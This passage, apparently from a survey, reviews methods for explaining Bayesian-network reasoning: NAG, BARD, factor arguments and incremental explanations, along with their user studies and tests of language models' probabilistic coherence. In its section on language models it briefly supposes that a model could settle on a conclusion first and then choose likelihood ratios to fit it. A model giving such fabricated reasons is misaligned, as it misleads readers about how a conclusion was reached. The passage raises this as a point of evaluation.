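The case for NAG's design is that an argument explains nothing to a reader who cannot follow it. A user model can help find the step where the reader will get stuck. In the 1999 paper's example, somebody has shot a spy called Scratchy, and NAG argues that his enemy Itchy is innocent. The marks under Scratchy's window match a ladder that belongs to the mayor, Poochie, and only Poochie could have used it. If the reader isn't sure that only Poochie could have used the ladder, the argument that he was at the window is strong in the normative model but only moderately strong in the user model. The gap between the two results shows that the argument needs more support for this reader. A program that only ranks the paths through a single network could not detect that need.

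The obvious objection is that choosing steps for their effect on the reader is persuasion. Hunter (2016), in *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, discusses programs that are openly meant to persuade, for example to get people to drink less alcohol. He argues that persuasion means selecting the arguments most likely to change somebody's mind, and that these can be inconsistent, irrational or untrue. How convincing an argument is therefore differs from how correct it is. One of his examples is the argument that there must be something in homeopathy because it has lasted so long, which some people find convincing. (He adds that bad arguments can backfire and may be unethical.)

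NAG's arguments must also pass the normative test. The homeopathy argument should fail it, since a treatment can survive for centuries without working. This test is a real safeguard, though weaker than it sounds, and Hunter's definition of persuasion doesn't require one.

The developers did not always put correctness first. The paper on the user model describes the aim as arguments "as close to normatively correct as such persuasiveness allows". The 1999 version improves on this by putting correctness first. If it cannot find an argument that passes in both networks, it adds propositions that only the normative model supports, and accepts the result if it reaches the normative target. If that fails too, it tries to argue for the opposite of the goal. As a last resort, it presents the strongest argument it has found for either side.

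A more serious problem is that the normative test covers only the evidence in the argument graph. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, one piece of evidence favours it by six to one, and another counts against it by six to one. The correct probability is still 50%. If the target is 80% to 90% in both networks and NAG can find no other evidence, its rules allow it to delete the contrary line of reasoning because it keeps the probability out of range. The probability is then 86%, and the argument passes both tests. NAG often mentions contrary evidence, such as Itchy's motive for the murder, but the test does not require it to.

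An operator could reduce this danger by setting both targets close to the probability that the complete normative network gives. If the user model described the reader correctly, the reader would then end up with about the right degree of belief, though perhaps not for all the right reasons. NAG avoided calculating this probability because doing so in a large network would take too long for an interactive program. Its partial calculation was also not always exact, because it treated loops differently from Pearl's standard method. The developers discovered this difference late, but saw no effect on the arguments in their examples.

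### When the user model is wrong

A mistake in the user model does not affect the normative test, but it can still make the argument ineffective. If NAG wrongly assumes that the reader knows something, it may leave out a step she needs. If it wrongly assumes that Professor H has a belief bias, it gives him the short argument, which justifies only a 70% belief, and he stays unconvinced. If he does have the bias, the short argument persuades him, but, as the model predicts, he ends up with a 90% belief, which is too strong.

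The reader may also know something the normative model lacks. In the murder example, she might believe that somebody saw Poochie in a toy shop on the night of the crime. NAG leaves this out of the argument graph because the graph contains only what the two networks share. NAG averages over the possible values of the toy shop sighting when it calculates her beliefs, and its argument never addresses the point most likely to make her doubt it.

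Interaction lets the reader object, but NAG can mistake her silence for acceptance. When an argument from the 1999 version includes a proposition that was only in the normative model, NAG adds the proposition to the user model unless she questions it, even though she might have missed it or failed to understand it.

The developers built both networks by hand for each new subject and type of reader. When they published *Using Argumentation Strategies in Automated Argument Generation* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb), they were still planning to compare the user model's predictions with real readers' beliefs. They also acknowledged in that paper that Bayesian calculation doesn't capture the rhetorical force of some arguments, such as one that starts by assuming the opposite of its conclusion.

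### What readers did with the arguments

The 1998 paper reports a small online test of the asteroid argument. The developers asked 32 people about four claims, chose a version of the argument to fit their answers, and asked again afterwards. Among those who had started with no opinion or a wrong one, these shares moved to the correct belief:

| Claim | Moved to the correct belief | Shift in standard deviations |
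|---|---|---|
| A large asteroid struck the Earth | 58% | 0.50 |
| The climate suddenly cooled | 36% | 0.32 |
| Whether iridium is abundant in the Earth's crust | 83% | 0.84 |
| Whether iridium is abundant in asteroids | 92.5% | 1.81 |

Only the last shift was statistically significant, and it is the least interesting because it concerns a fact that NAG took from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which readers could learn without following any probabilistic reasoning. The test had no comparison group, so a plain encyclopaedia article might have produced as large a shift.

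For the murder mystery, 16 current and former members of the developers' department used the interactive version. Their average belief in Itchy's guilt was 41% after NAG's first argument and 36% after they explored it, not a significant change. Their confidence in their answers fell after the first argument, perhaps because it contradicted their intuitions, and rose again as they explored it. Several said NAG should have considered other factors.

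The developers also asked people which form of argument they preferred. Forty people read arguments about whether the existence of evil disproves God, and they were evenly split between three forms. Thirty-five people read the asteroid arguments, and they preferred the form that went from the evidence to the conclusion over two that started by supposing the asteroid had or had not struck. Some liked it because it contained more information, which suggests that NAG may sometimes have cut too much from its arguments.

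These tests measured whether readers moved towards NAG's conclusion and which text they liked, so the results are mostly evidence about persuasion and plausibility. The developers could have used NAG's "what if" questions to test intelligibility. For example, they could have asked readers to predict how the probability of Itchy's guilt would change if the marks under the window had matched his ladder, and then compared the predictions with NAG's answer.

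### BARD: building the network yourself

Korb and Zukerman later worked on BARD, a system for people who need to reason about uncertain evidence but have no training in Bayesian networks. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes how users build a network themselves in six guided steps, from defining the problem to writing a report. They can work alone or in a group whose members use pseudonyms and attempt each step before seeing each other's answers.

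BARD also writes explanations, but it reports the probabilities that the user's own network gives before and after the evidence, rather than aiming for a target degree of belief. In one training problem, a swimmer called Sam has a 1% prior probability of taking steroids. A positive test raises this to 32%, and a positive result on her second sample raises it to 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she took a permitted medicine that can also cause positive results, and the probability falls to 49%. BARD's summary gives the starting probability, the evidence and the change. A longer version covers the reliability of each source and the effect of each piece of evidence.

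Two controlled studies tested whether BARD's users reasoned better. In Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues' *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), 29 people used the single-user version of BARD, and a control group of 30 had a blank Word document and general advice about probability. Everyone wrote reports on three difficult problems, which independent raters marked. BARD users got 48% of the available marks on average, compared with 32% for the control group. On the questions the problems explicitly asked, the scores were 48% and 20%. These differences are large, at 0.85 and 1.62 times the control group's standard deviation. However, BARD users had three and a half hours of training, compared with one and a half for the control group. The raters could also see that there were two types of report, though nobody told them which was which.

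In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the whole system over five weeks. They randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone with Google's office software and, if they wished, the best pen-and-paper methods. The teams did better on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. Because the study compared teams with BARD to individuals without it, it cannot separate the benefit of the networks from that of teamwork or the report template. Many people also dropped out. Nicholson and her co-authors report that 145 of 198 team members took part in all five weeks, compared with 23 of the 44 people who started in the control group.

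BARD's own research team designed the problems for both studies. IARPA planned an independent test, but so many volunteers left that the test ended early without usable data. The problems in the team study also supplied the probabilities people needed, whereas real analysts often have to estimate them.

The results are good evidence that BARD as a whole helps people solve problems of this kind, but they don't show that its written explanations help, because both studies tested the explanations only as part of a larger package. Nicholson and colleagues say they had not yet tested whether the automated explanations, or any part of them, improved people's answers.

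## Factor arguments: turning a Bayesian network's calculation into ranked paragraphs

NAG chose what to include in an argument by predicting how a particular reader would respond. A newer method has no model of the reader and ranks its material only by the strength of the evidence. It comes from Sevilla's *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021). Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, later revised it and tested it on readers. The program finds the paths along which evidence reaches the variable that a user has asked about, scores each path, and writes a paragraph about each one, strongest first. Sevilla's name for such a path, or for a set of paths that belong together, is a factor argument. ("Factor" is a technical word for a table of numbers, such as the probability tables in a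 Bayesian network.)

The main example uses ASIA, a small teaching network about lung disease. Smoking can lead to lung cancer and to bronchitis, and a visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely. Tuberculosis and cancer both point to a variable that is true if the patient has either disease. That variable affects the X-ray and, together with bronchitis, shortness of breath. Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray and bronchitis but no tuberculosis, and her doctor wants to know about lung cancer. Sevilla's program writes two paragraphs, which run roughly like this:

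- The abnormal X-ray is evidence of a lung disease (strong inference). A lung disease without tuberculosis is evidence of lung cancer (strong inference).
- Bronchitis is evidence that the patient smokes (moderate inference). Smoking causes lung cancer (weak inference).

### What earlier methods left unsolved

INSITE, the 1992 program that left findings out and recalculated, also looked for chains of variables between a finding and the conclusion. According to *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020), it dropped any chain that contained a variable whose probability had hardly changed, then removed arrows from the remaining chains to see which ones mattered. Sevilla considers this approach too limited when chains interact, as they do in the example above, where an abnormal X-ray points to cancer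 much more clearly if the patient doesn't have tuberculosis.

In 2012, Jeroen Keppens distinguished arguments that each support a conclusion independently from "linked" arguments, whose strength depends on one another. Sevilla started from this distinction but wanted a numerical test for it. Sjoerd Timmer and colleagues instead developed support graphs, which arrange all the evidence for a conclusion into a series of inferences. When an inference has several premises, the graph doesn't separate their contributions, so a reader could learn that the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis together point to cancer, but not how much each one contributes. *Explainable Bayesian Network Query Results via Natural Language Generation Systems* (Keppens, 2019) outlines a text generator that would build on support graphs and tailor its account to the user's needs.

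Sevilla's method scores each path between bronchitis and shortness of breath, so it can show whether the direct path matters more than the one through smoking and lung cancer. SHAP, a popular general-purpose method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, can show that bronchitis matters but doesn't directly compare the paths.

### How the program scores a path

The program starts by listing the paths from each piece of evidence to the target, leaving out any that pass through another variable whose value is already known. It then works along each path one probability table at a time. For each state x of the next variable, it calculates:

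effect on x = Σ (table entry × weights of the premises) ÷ Σ (table entry)

Both sums cover every row of the table in which the next variable has state x. If the user has entered a premise as evidence, its observed state has weight 1 and its other states have weight 0. If the premise is an intermediate variable, its weights are the effects from the previous step.

In the standard version of ASIA, 98% of patients with tuberculosis or cancer have an abnormal X-ray, and so do 5% of the others. The first step therefore gives "tuberculosis or cancer" an effect of 0.98 for true and 0.05 for false, a ratio of 19.6 to 1. In a patient without tuberculosis, "tuberculosis or cancer" means cancer, so the second step leaves the ratio unchanged. The strength of the argument is the natural logarithm of 19.6, or 2.98. This is about 13 decibans, the unit used for the clinic example, and almost the same as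 the strength of the clinic's positive test. A negative strength means the argument counts against the target. If the target has more than two states, the program compares the chosen state with the average of the others.

The division removes information that was in the table before any evidence arrived. In ASIA, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Without the division, learning that a patient smokes would give a ratio of 0.10 to 0.90 and look like strong evidence against cancer, because most smokers don't have it. With the division, the ratio is 1.9 to 1 in favour of cancer.

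The arguments' effects multiply the prior odds, as likelihood ratios do:

| | Odds multiplied by | Probability of lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | | 5.5% |
| Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis | 19.6 | 53% |
| Bronchitis | 1.3 | 60% |

All three probabilities agree with an exact calculation. The explanation is less accurate in other networks, and sometimes in this one.

### When two paths need one paragraph

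Some pieces of evidence have to be considered together to judge their strength. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with an AND-gate, an effect that occurs only when two causes are both present. Suppose each cause has a probability of 50%, so the effect starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Under the step formula, each cause multiplies these odds by 3 to 1, which is right for one cause alone because it raises the probability to 50%. If the program described the causes in separate paragraphs, a reader who combined them would multiply the odds by 9 and get 75%, although the effect is certain when both causes are present. The formula gives 1 to 0 when it is applied to both causes together, so the program has to put them in the same paragraph.

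Separate paragraphs can also overstate the evidence. If the two nurses at the clinic both read the same test strip correctly and report a positive result, each report alone multiplies the odds of infection by 20. Two separate paragraphs would suggest a factor of 400 and a probability of 80%. Since there is only one strip, the true factor is still 20 and the probability is 17%. The formula also gives 20 for the two reports together, so the program would again join them.

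To decide which arguments to join, the program compares the effect of the combined argument with the product of the separate effects. It treats the arguments as independent if the two results are close enough in log-odds, and the user chooses how close. In Sevilla's 2021 report, a threshold of 0.03 is enough to separate the two paths from bronchitis to shortness of breath, but other examples use a much looser 0.5. A difference of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of 1.65, which can turn 50% into 62%. That is a large interaction to leave out of an explanation, and a change just above 0.5 counts as "moderate" in the program's own vocabulary.

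### From strengths to sentences

After ranking the arguments, the program shows the first few, or all those above a chosen strength, and fills in a template for every step. It uses "causes" when an inference runs from cause to effect and "is evidence that" when it runs the other way. Each step also gets a word for the size of the change. The 2024 version uses this scale:

| Word | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
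|---|---|---|
| Certainly | more than 10 | more than 22,000 |
| Strongly | 1 to 10 | 2.7 to 22,000 |
| Moderately | 0.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Weakly | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Tenuously | less than 0.1 | less than 1.1 |

Choosing words by log-odds improves on QIQ, which chose its comparison phrases by the difference between two probabilities. Equally strong pieces of evidence now get the same word whatever the starting probability. But the scale is very uneven. Evidence that triples the odds gets the same word, "strongly", as evidence that multiplies them by 20,000. If the probability of lung cancer starts at 5.5%, "strongly more likely" could mean anything from 14% to 99.9%.

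The X-ray argument makes lung cancer "strongly more likely", which is a fair description of a ratio of 19.6. The program's shortest format, the overview, leaves out the intermediate steps and overstates the conclusion of the same argument. It prints that, since the X-ray is abnormal and tuberculosis is absent, "we infer" that lung cancer is present, although the probability of cancer at this point is 53%. A doctor who read only the overview could easily mistake a nearly even chance for a diagnosis.

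The problem arises because the template names whichever state the evidence favours, even if that state is still improbable. Suppose the doctor also knows that the patient doesn't smoke (and knows nothing about bronchitis). Smoking status now has its own argument, with a strength of −1.75, and the probability of cancer is only 16.5%. The X-ray argument still has a strength of 2.98, so readers would still first see an overview with the conclusion that she has cancer. They would then see one for smoking with the conclusion that she doesn't. Both strengths are correct, but the overviews leave out the patient's low prior probability of cancer. Replacing "we infer" with the prior and posterior probabilities would easily fix this. These figures did appear above the paragraphs in the version that Sevilla and colleagues showed to readers.

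The program has two longer formats. In the direct format, it describes every step in the same way. In the contrastive format, it explains rival causes by first describing what the evidence would usually suggest and then what the other cause changes. For the X-ray, it writes that a patient with tuberculosis or cancer usually has cancer, and that the absence of tuberculosis makes cancer more certain.

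### How closely the arguments match the network

Sevilla tested how faithful the arguments were by multiplying their effects by the prior odds and comparing the result with that of message passing. He used 200 random queries on ASIA and 200 on ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables. As a baseline, he assumed that the evidence changed nothing.

| Mean error | ASIA | ALARM |
|---|---|---|
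| Probability, using the arguments | 7.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Probability, assuming no change | 17.2 points | 22.4 points |
| Log-odds, using the arguments | 1.28 | 2.01 |
| Log-odds, assuming no change | 1.49 | 2.06 |

The arguments are clearly better than nothing when error is measured in probabilities, but on ALARM they are hardly better when it is measured in log-odds, which the method itself uses to rank evidence. A log-odds error of 2.01 means the odds are wrong by a factor of more than seven. Sevilla described the approximation for ASIA as imperfect but "qualitatively right". He found the ALARM results less clear-cut, perhaps because the program had to take shortcuts to handle the larger network.

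The 2024 paper extended the test to seven networks with between 5 and 37 variables. The mean error ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points, and the rank correlation with message passing was at least 0.92 in every network. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the queries by probability in the same order.) The correlation is encouraging, but some of it arises only because both calculations start from the same prior. An average error of ten points would also be enough to move the 53% for lung cancer below 50%.

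Sevilla and colleagues found that the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence, and left the reason for future work. They also acknowledge that the step formula is "purely heuristic" and has no clear meaning in probability theory. The clinic network suggests at least part of the reason for the overstatement. A positive test raises the probability of infection from 1% to 17% and the probability of fever from 10.5% to 18.4%, but the step formula puts fever at 23%. The formula uses the table that connects infection to fever but not the one that gives infection's starting probability of 1%, so the result is the same as if infection had started at 50% and risen to 95%. The bronchitis paragraph for ASIA avoids this error only because exactly half of the patients in that network smoke.

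Speed also limits the method. The number of possible paths grows very rapidly with the number of variables, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with the number of paths. To save time, the program can ignore long paths, or it can combine no more than two paths at a time and then merge any pairs in the result that still interact. Allowing larger combinations took much longer and didn't noticeably reduce the error. Even with the limit of two, Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method only for networks of around 20 variables with few interlocking loops.

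Factor arguments therefore accurately reflect many of the relations in a network's tables, but match its answer only roughly. They also don't record the program's steps. The formula resembles message passing, but message passing doesn't divide by the table's totals or sort its messages into separate arguments.

### The incremental method

The main alternative in Sevilla's user study was the method of Kyrimi and colleagues, who wanted something quick enough for an emergency department. It gives the reader three levels of detail:

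1. A list of the important evidence, divided into items that support the overall change and items that don't.
2. The important intermediate variables, with their new probabilities.
3. The evidence that supports or opposes the change in each intermediate variable.

The program measures importance as INSITE did, by removing one item at a time. It lowers its threshold until at least half of the items count as important. Unlike factor arguments, the method also works with continuous variables, such as blood pressure, which are common in medical networks.

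Their example is a trauma patient at risk of coagulopathy, a disorder in which blood fails to clot properly. Her risk is 11%, which is 14% higher than the average trauma patient's. The explanation sorts the evidence into two lists that a doctor can check in seconds. The supporting list includes fluids given before she reached hospital, a low score on a test of consciousness and blood in the chest. The other list includes her blood pressure and the absence of a long bone fracture.

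They are less useful for following the reasoning. The second level reports that the patient's blood flow to the tissues is probably normal and that her injuries are more likely than average to be severe, but not that these two facts push the risk of coagulopathy in opposite directions. Removing one item at a time can also hide the importance of overlapping evidence. If two nurses read the same strip, removing either report alone changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant. A factor argument would combine the two reports and show what conclusion they support.

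Kyrimi and colleagues tested the explanations with 16 clinicians and ten cases. They asked the clinicians which facts mattered in each case, then compared the answers with the program's list. In 71% of the 160 responses, the list contained at least half of the facts the clinician had mentioned. The program's lists were short, but the researchers didn't count extra items against it, so a list of all the evidence would have scored 100%. The result doesn't show that the clinicians and the network reasoned in the same way.

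The researchers also examined whether explanations increased trust, but they had selected only cases that the network got right, where more trust is a good thing. A study would need to include some bad predictions to show whether an explanation helps doctors notice them or persuades doctors to accept them.

### What readers thought of the paragraphs

Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 people from their professional network, mostly with backgrounds in computer science or engineering. Only two described themselves as experienced users of Bayesian networks. Each participant saw two of three scenarios based on ASIA. The baseline explanation just gave the evidence and the change in probability, next to pictures of the network before and after. Participants saw this first, followed by factor arguments and the incremental method in varying order. The researchers dropped four people who had misunderstood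 the task or rushed through it. The remaining ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Baseline | Factor arguments | Incremental method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| Helped me understand how and why the probabilities changed | 3.24 | 4.10 | 3.15 |

The differences in understanding were statistically significant, but factor arguments weren't significantly easier to follow than the baseline. When participants chose the most helpful explanation, factor arguments got 27 votes, the baseline 9 and the incremental method 5. Some people found the paragraphs too detailed, while others liked the detail. With the incremental method, some didn't understand why the program had ignored part of the evidence or what a "non-supporting" factor was.

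The study's comparison used the researchers' own version of the incremental method, which differed from the original in at least one way. In Kyrimi's example, a "14% increase" is relative to the patient's starting risk. In Sevilla's survey, a change from 55.0% to 80.7% appears as a 25.7% increase, which is the difference in percentage points. This discrepancy probably didn't decide the result, but it's another reason not to treat the ratings as an evaluation of the original method.

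Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín followed this up in 2025 with a study of 124 members of the public, *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*. Participants read an introduction to Bayesian networks and took a five-question quiz. They then saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with two factor arguments. The researchers excluded 36 people, 25 of them for getting fewer than four quiz answers right, and analysed the responses of the other 88. Most of the 88 agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

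It's hard to tell how much the explanation helped. Before seeing it, participants rated whether the prediction was clear and justified and whether it needed an explanation. Afterwards they rated different statements, so the two sets of answers can't show a rise in understanding. Everyone saw the same method, so there was no comparison group. The exclusions also removed many of the people who were most likely to struggle. The researchers left reasoning about rival causes out of the introduction because it might be too difficult for the public, although they had chosen cases that involved it.

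The written comments are more informative than the ratings. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and someone's medical treatment had cost about $10,000. This evidence raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%, but one of the two paragraphs said that the brakes and the medical bill together "weakly" raised the likelihood. Several participants couldn't reconcile words like this with the large change on the screen.

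Babakov and colleagues explain that each paragraph describes the effect of one path, while the display showed the result of all the evidence. The readers' complaint was still reasonable, because they had only words for the strengths of the paths and couldn't check whether the two paragraphs accounted for the result. A change from 12.8% to 55.3% multiplies the odds by about 8.4, and "weakly" covers factors up to about 1.6. If the two paths accounted for the whole change, the stronger one must have multiplied the odds by at least five. Some readers asked for the numerical effect of each step, which the program had already calculated.

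Others asked where the starting probabilities came from. Factor arguments can't answer this because they explain what follows from the tables without justifying the tables themselves.

### Could the ratings have detected a wrong explanation?

Neither study deliberately gave readers a wrong explanation, so neither can show whether readers would have rated one lower. A paragraph with the right format and a sensible medical story might have scored just as well if the strengths had been changed or an important path left out. High ratings are evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful or intelligible.

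In one of the explanations in the 2024 survey, a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no shortness of breath, and the probability that she does not have bronchitis rises from 55.0% to 80.7%. According to the factor argument, which starts with both findings, the X-ray makes tuberculosis or cancer strongly more likely, and this, together with the absence of breathlessness, makes it strongly more likely that she doesn't have bronchitis. Most readers would conclude that the abnormal X-ray is evidence against bronchitis.

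In fact, the abnormal X-ray is evidence *for* bronchitis. With the standard ASIA tables, the absence of breathlessness alone would raise the probability of no bronchitis to 84.7%, and the X-ray brings it down to 80.7%. Part of the reason is that cancer suggests smoking, which also causes bronchitis. The paragraph is correct about the two findings as a pair, but it doesn't show that they have opposite effects. Sevilla found a very similar fault in support graphs, which didn't separate the contributions of different premises.

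The program had the information needed to avoid this. By its own formula, the absence of breathlessness favours "no bronchitis" by 4 to 1 on its own, but by only 3.1 to 1 once the X-ray is taken into account. An explanation in the contrastive format would have stated that the likely tuberculosis or cancer doesn't make the absence of bronchitis more certain, but the survey used the direct format. The incremental method did better here because it named only the absence of breathlessness as supporting evidence, though it left out the X-ray's small effect in the other direction.

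Asking people whether bronchitis would be more or less likely if the X-ray had been normal could reveal this mistake. It would be less likely, because the probability of no bronchitis would then be 85%, but someone who trusted the paragraph would probably answer the opposite. Asking people to rate how well they feel they understand can't reveal the mistake.

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2022) compared a wider range of methods in *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience*. They surveyed people on how well they felt they understood four kinds of explanation: Kyrimi's method, arguments from Timmer's support graphs, a method based on legal scenarios, and a verbal description of the single most probable combination of events. According to Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*,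 the 2022 study also measured people's performance. It predates the 2024 version of factor arguments and didn't include them.

Nyberg and colleagues, several of whom had worked on BARD, ran a stronger test of intelligibility. They randomly assigned 124 people to see written explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both, or neither. They then scored everyone on the same types of multiple-choice question about two small networks. Each network had two versions, with different probability tables and different right answers, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense alone.

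All three kinds of explanation improved answers about how much a finding mattered, which paths carried its influence, and how findings affected one another. Words and diagrams together did better than words alone on questions about paths, and better than diagrams alone on questions about how much a finding mattered. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand from templates, and they measured how much each finding mattered by how far it changed the probability given all the others. The results therefore support explaining paths and interactions in general, but they don't test Sevilla's program.

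Many of the questions also asked for something the explanation already contained. For example, a reader could learn that a path "greatly increases" the probability of a disease by finding that phrase in the text. These questions test whether people can find and interpret the right part of an explanation, which is useful but easier than reasoning with it. A smaller set asked what would happen after a new finding that the explanation didn't mention, and the researchers expected explanations to help less with these.

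Researchers could also use the paired networks to easily test the effect of a wrong explanation, by showing some readers the explanation for one version while asking them about the other. If those readers rated the explanation as highly as readers who saw the right one, but got more answers wrong, the ratings would be measuring plausibility rather than understanding.

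## Language models that state probabilities, and those that pass the calculation to a program

The programs that write factor arguments start from a Bayesian network, so anyone can compare their explanations with the network's tables. A language model can write the same kind of explanation without a network. If somebody asks how likely a building project is to finish late, the model can give a prior, list the evidence with a likelihood ratio for each item, and end with a posterior. The model can instead translate the question into a formal problem and pass it to an ordinary program to solve. Readers can then inspect the program's calculation, but not the model's translation of the question.

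### Checking an explanation against its own numbers

Suppose the model puts the prior probability of a delay at 10%, cites two independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 6 and 2, and concludes that a delay is 85% likely. The prior odds are 1:9 and the evidence multiplies them by 12, which gives 12:9, or a probability of 57%. To reach 85%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 51. The stated evidence is too weak by a factor of more than four, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given.

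This check can't show whether the model made an arithmetic mistake, relied on evidence that it left out, or reached 85% in some other way and added the numbers afterwards. It is also easy to pass, because a model that had settled on 85% before it wrote anything could choose likelihood ratios to fit. Here, changing the second ratio from 2 to 8.5 would have given exactly 85%. Only experiments that change the question or the written reasoning could reveal that the ratios were chosen this way.

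Many explanations also describe evidence as "strong" or "weak" without giving a ratio, but researchers can ask for the missing numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the game of 20 Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers tell the model what to think of and record the probability it gives each answer, which is the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs. Models that reason in writing have to state these probabilities. For other models, the researchers use the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

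### Whether separate answers fit together

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Researchers usually test a model's coherence by asking it related questions in separate conversations. Giving coherent answers this way is harder than writing one consistent explanation, because the model can't use its earlier answers to make the next one match.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models had to reply with only a number. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A" must equal the probability of "A or B". The models' answers broke rules like this one in the same pattern as people's answers.

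One explanation for this pattern is that people and models pull every estimate towards 50%. Suppose the true probabilities in the rule above are 20%, 10% and 30%, and somebody shrinks each by a fifth and then adds ten points. The answers become 26%, 18% and 34%, and the first two add up to 44% instead of the 34% that the rule requires. Rules with the same number of terms on each side still hold, because the added points cancel out. Zhu and Griffiths favour this explanation, though they acknowledge that their results don't distinguish it from a rival explanation based on random noise. The larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

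Coherence also applies to updating. Before her test, the patient at the clinic has a 1% chance of being infected. A positive result would raise this to 17%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.2%. Weighted by how likely each result is, these two figures average 1%. In general, new evidence should not be expected to change a probability on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated this requirement in controlled experiments.

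*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently. Its measure is the correlation between expected and observed updates, so a model could get a perfect score even if every update were half as large as it should be. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) found that the leading models of the time failed at basic probabilistic reasoning. It argued that the failures were so large that making models bigger might not remove them completely.

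The best models of late 2026 do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on problems with a hidden variable. In one, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reader has to judge from past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, then measured the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer that its other figures implied:

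| Model | Average gap in log-odds, all problems | Average gap, verbal problems with several linked claims | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1,100 |

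For the two most coherent models, the average gap was less than two percentage points. A gap of 0.80, which is the difference between 50% and 69%, is much more serious. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts. All seven models were close to perfect on simpler problems that stated every number. Six of the seven also had small gaps on fault-diagnosis problems described only in words, so verbal evidence wasn't the main difficulty.

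More reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two best models wrote the least, and when Potash worded the same question three ways, the wording that produced more reasoning gave no better results. Rewording also helped separate two kinds of incoherence. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's answers varied about as much, but many of its gaps appeared in every wording.

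Two of the models made a mistake about batteries that technicians had charged either slowly or fast. DeepSeek had to say how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if somebody charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. It answered 67%, which was the rate among the batteries that technicians had *chosen* to charge slowly, mostly from the line that did better with slow charging. The correct answer was 60.5%, and DeepSeek gave every figure needed to calculate it in separate answers. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging, although it too had the right reasons available.

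Coherent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the correct ones by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times its average gap, though part of this error comes from having to guess what number a word like "usually" stood for. On *JevBench* (2026), another test of coherence, a model that gives every option the same probability, whatever the question, scores 89.4 out of 100, although its accuracy is no better than chance.

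Incoherence is more informative, because larger gaps between the implied and direct answers went with larger errors in all seven of Potash's models. A gap is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. But it doesn't show which answer to trust, since the implied answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. If a model's reasons imply 57% but it concludes 85%, a reader should trust both numbers less rather than replace 85% with 57%.

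### Training models on a Bayesian program's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how language models update on new evidence without asking them for any probabilities. A model acts as a travel agent for a simulated customer and recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The customer then reveals which flight she prefers. Over five rounds, a good agent should learn a lot about what she wants. The researchers compared the models with a "Bayesian Assistant", a program that starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities exactly after each choice.

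| Correct recommendations | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

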